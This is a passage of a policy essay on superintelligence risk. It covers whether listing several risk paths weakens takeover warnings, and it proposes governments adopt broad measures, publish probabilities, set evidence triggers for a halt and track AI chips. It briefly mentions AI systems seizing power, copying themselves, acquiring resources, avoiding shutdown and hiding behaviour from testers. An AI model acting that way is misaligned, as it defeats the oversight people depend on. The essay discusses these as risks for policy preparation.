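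Carefully studying one path can sometimes settle whether it could happen. In 1942, according to Homeland Security News Wire, physicists preparing to build the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first test went ahead three years later. They could calculate this because they had a theory that covered the case. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would want, so studying the path to takeover can show which assumptions matter most but can't yet rule takeover out.

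Governments can't entirely avoid estimating probabilities. If a budget can pay for work on only two paths out of five, whoever divides it must judge which are more likely or more harmful. Writing those judgements down, even as rough ranges, lets others criticise them.

### Whether a long list weakens a warning

Defenders of the takeover scenario can object that attention to alternatives is itself dangerous, because policymakers are less likely to act urgently on a warning that superintelligence could kill everyone if it is one of six scenarios on a list. Support theory gives this objection some backing, since a longer list can make takeover seem less likely. Companies that want to avoid regulation could also use the uncertainty as an excuse to carry on. And if takeover is both likely and close, a superintelligence that seizes power would make most work on the other paths irrelevant.

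Gyges thinks campaigns for a ban also do harm, because they add noise that makes it harder to introduce other measures, such as safety tests and conditions for releasing a model. Neither claim is supported by a measurement of the effect on policy. Even a single, well-supported warning may bring little action, as with the warnings before Covid-19. AI as Normal Technology reports that at least 11 high-level panels have recommended better pandemic preparations since the 2009 swine flu outbreak, and that governments never carried out most of their recommendations.

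Listing several paths can even win support for strong measures. Scher and colleagues point out that people who don't fear misalignment may back a halt because they fear unemployment, war or surveillance. They also suggest building up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more transparency and international cooperation, so governments could begin there without agreeing about what comes later.

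Connecting the list to decisions would answer the objection. A government should now adopt the measures that help on several paths, and publish a rough probability for each path so that the six don't look equally likely. It should also say in advance what evidence would make it move towards a halt. For example, it could commit to seeking one if independent testers found that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The government would then find it harder to use uncertainty as an excuse, because everyone would know what evidence it was waiting for.

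This works only if some warning arrives in time. Soares thinks it may not, and a capable enough system might hide the behaviour testers are looking for. So a government should prepare to act before any warning comes. A halt depends on knowing where the chips are, and according to Scher and colleagues, they become harder to find as they spread. Locating them now would keep a halt possible, even for a government that doubts it will ever need one.
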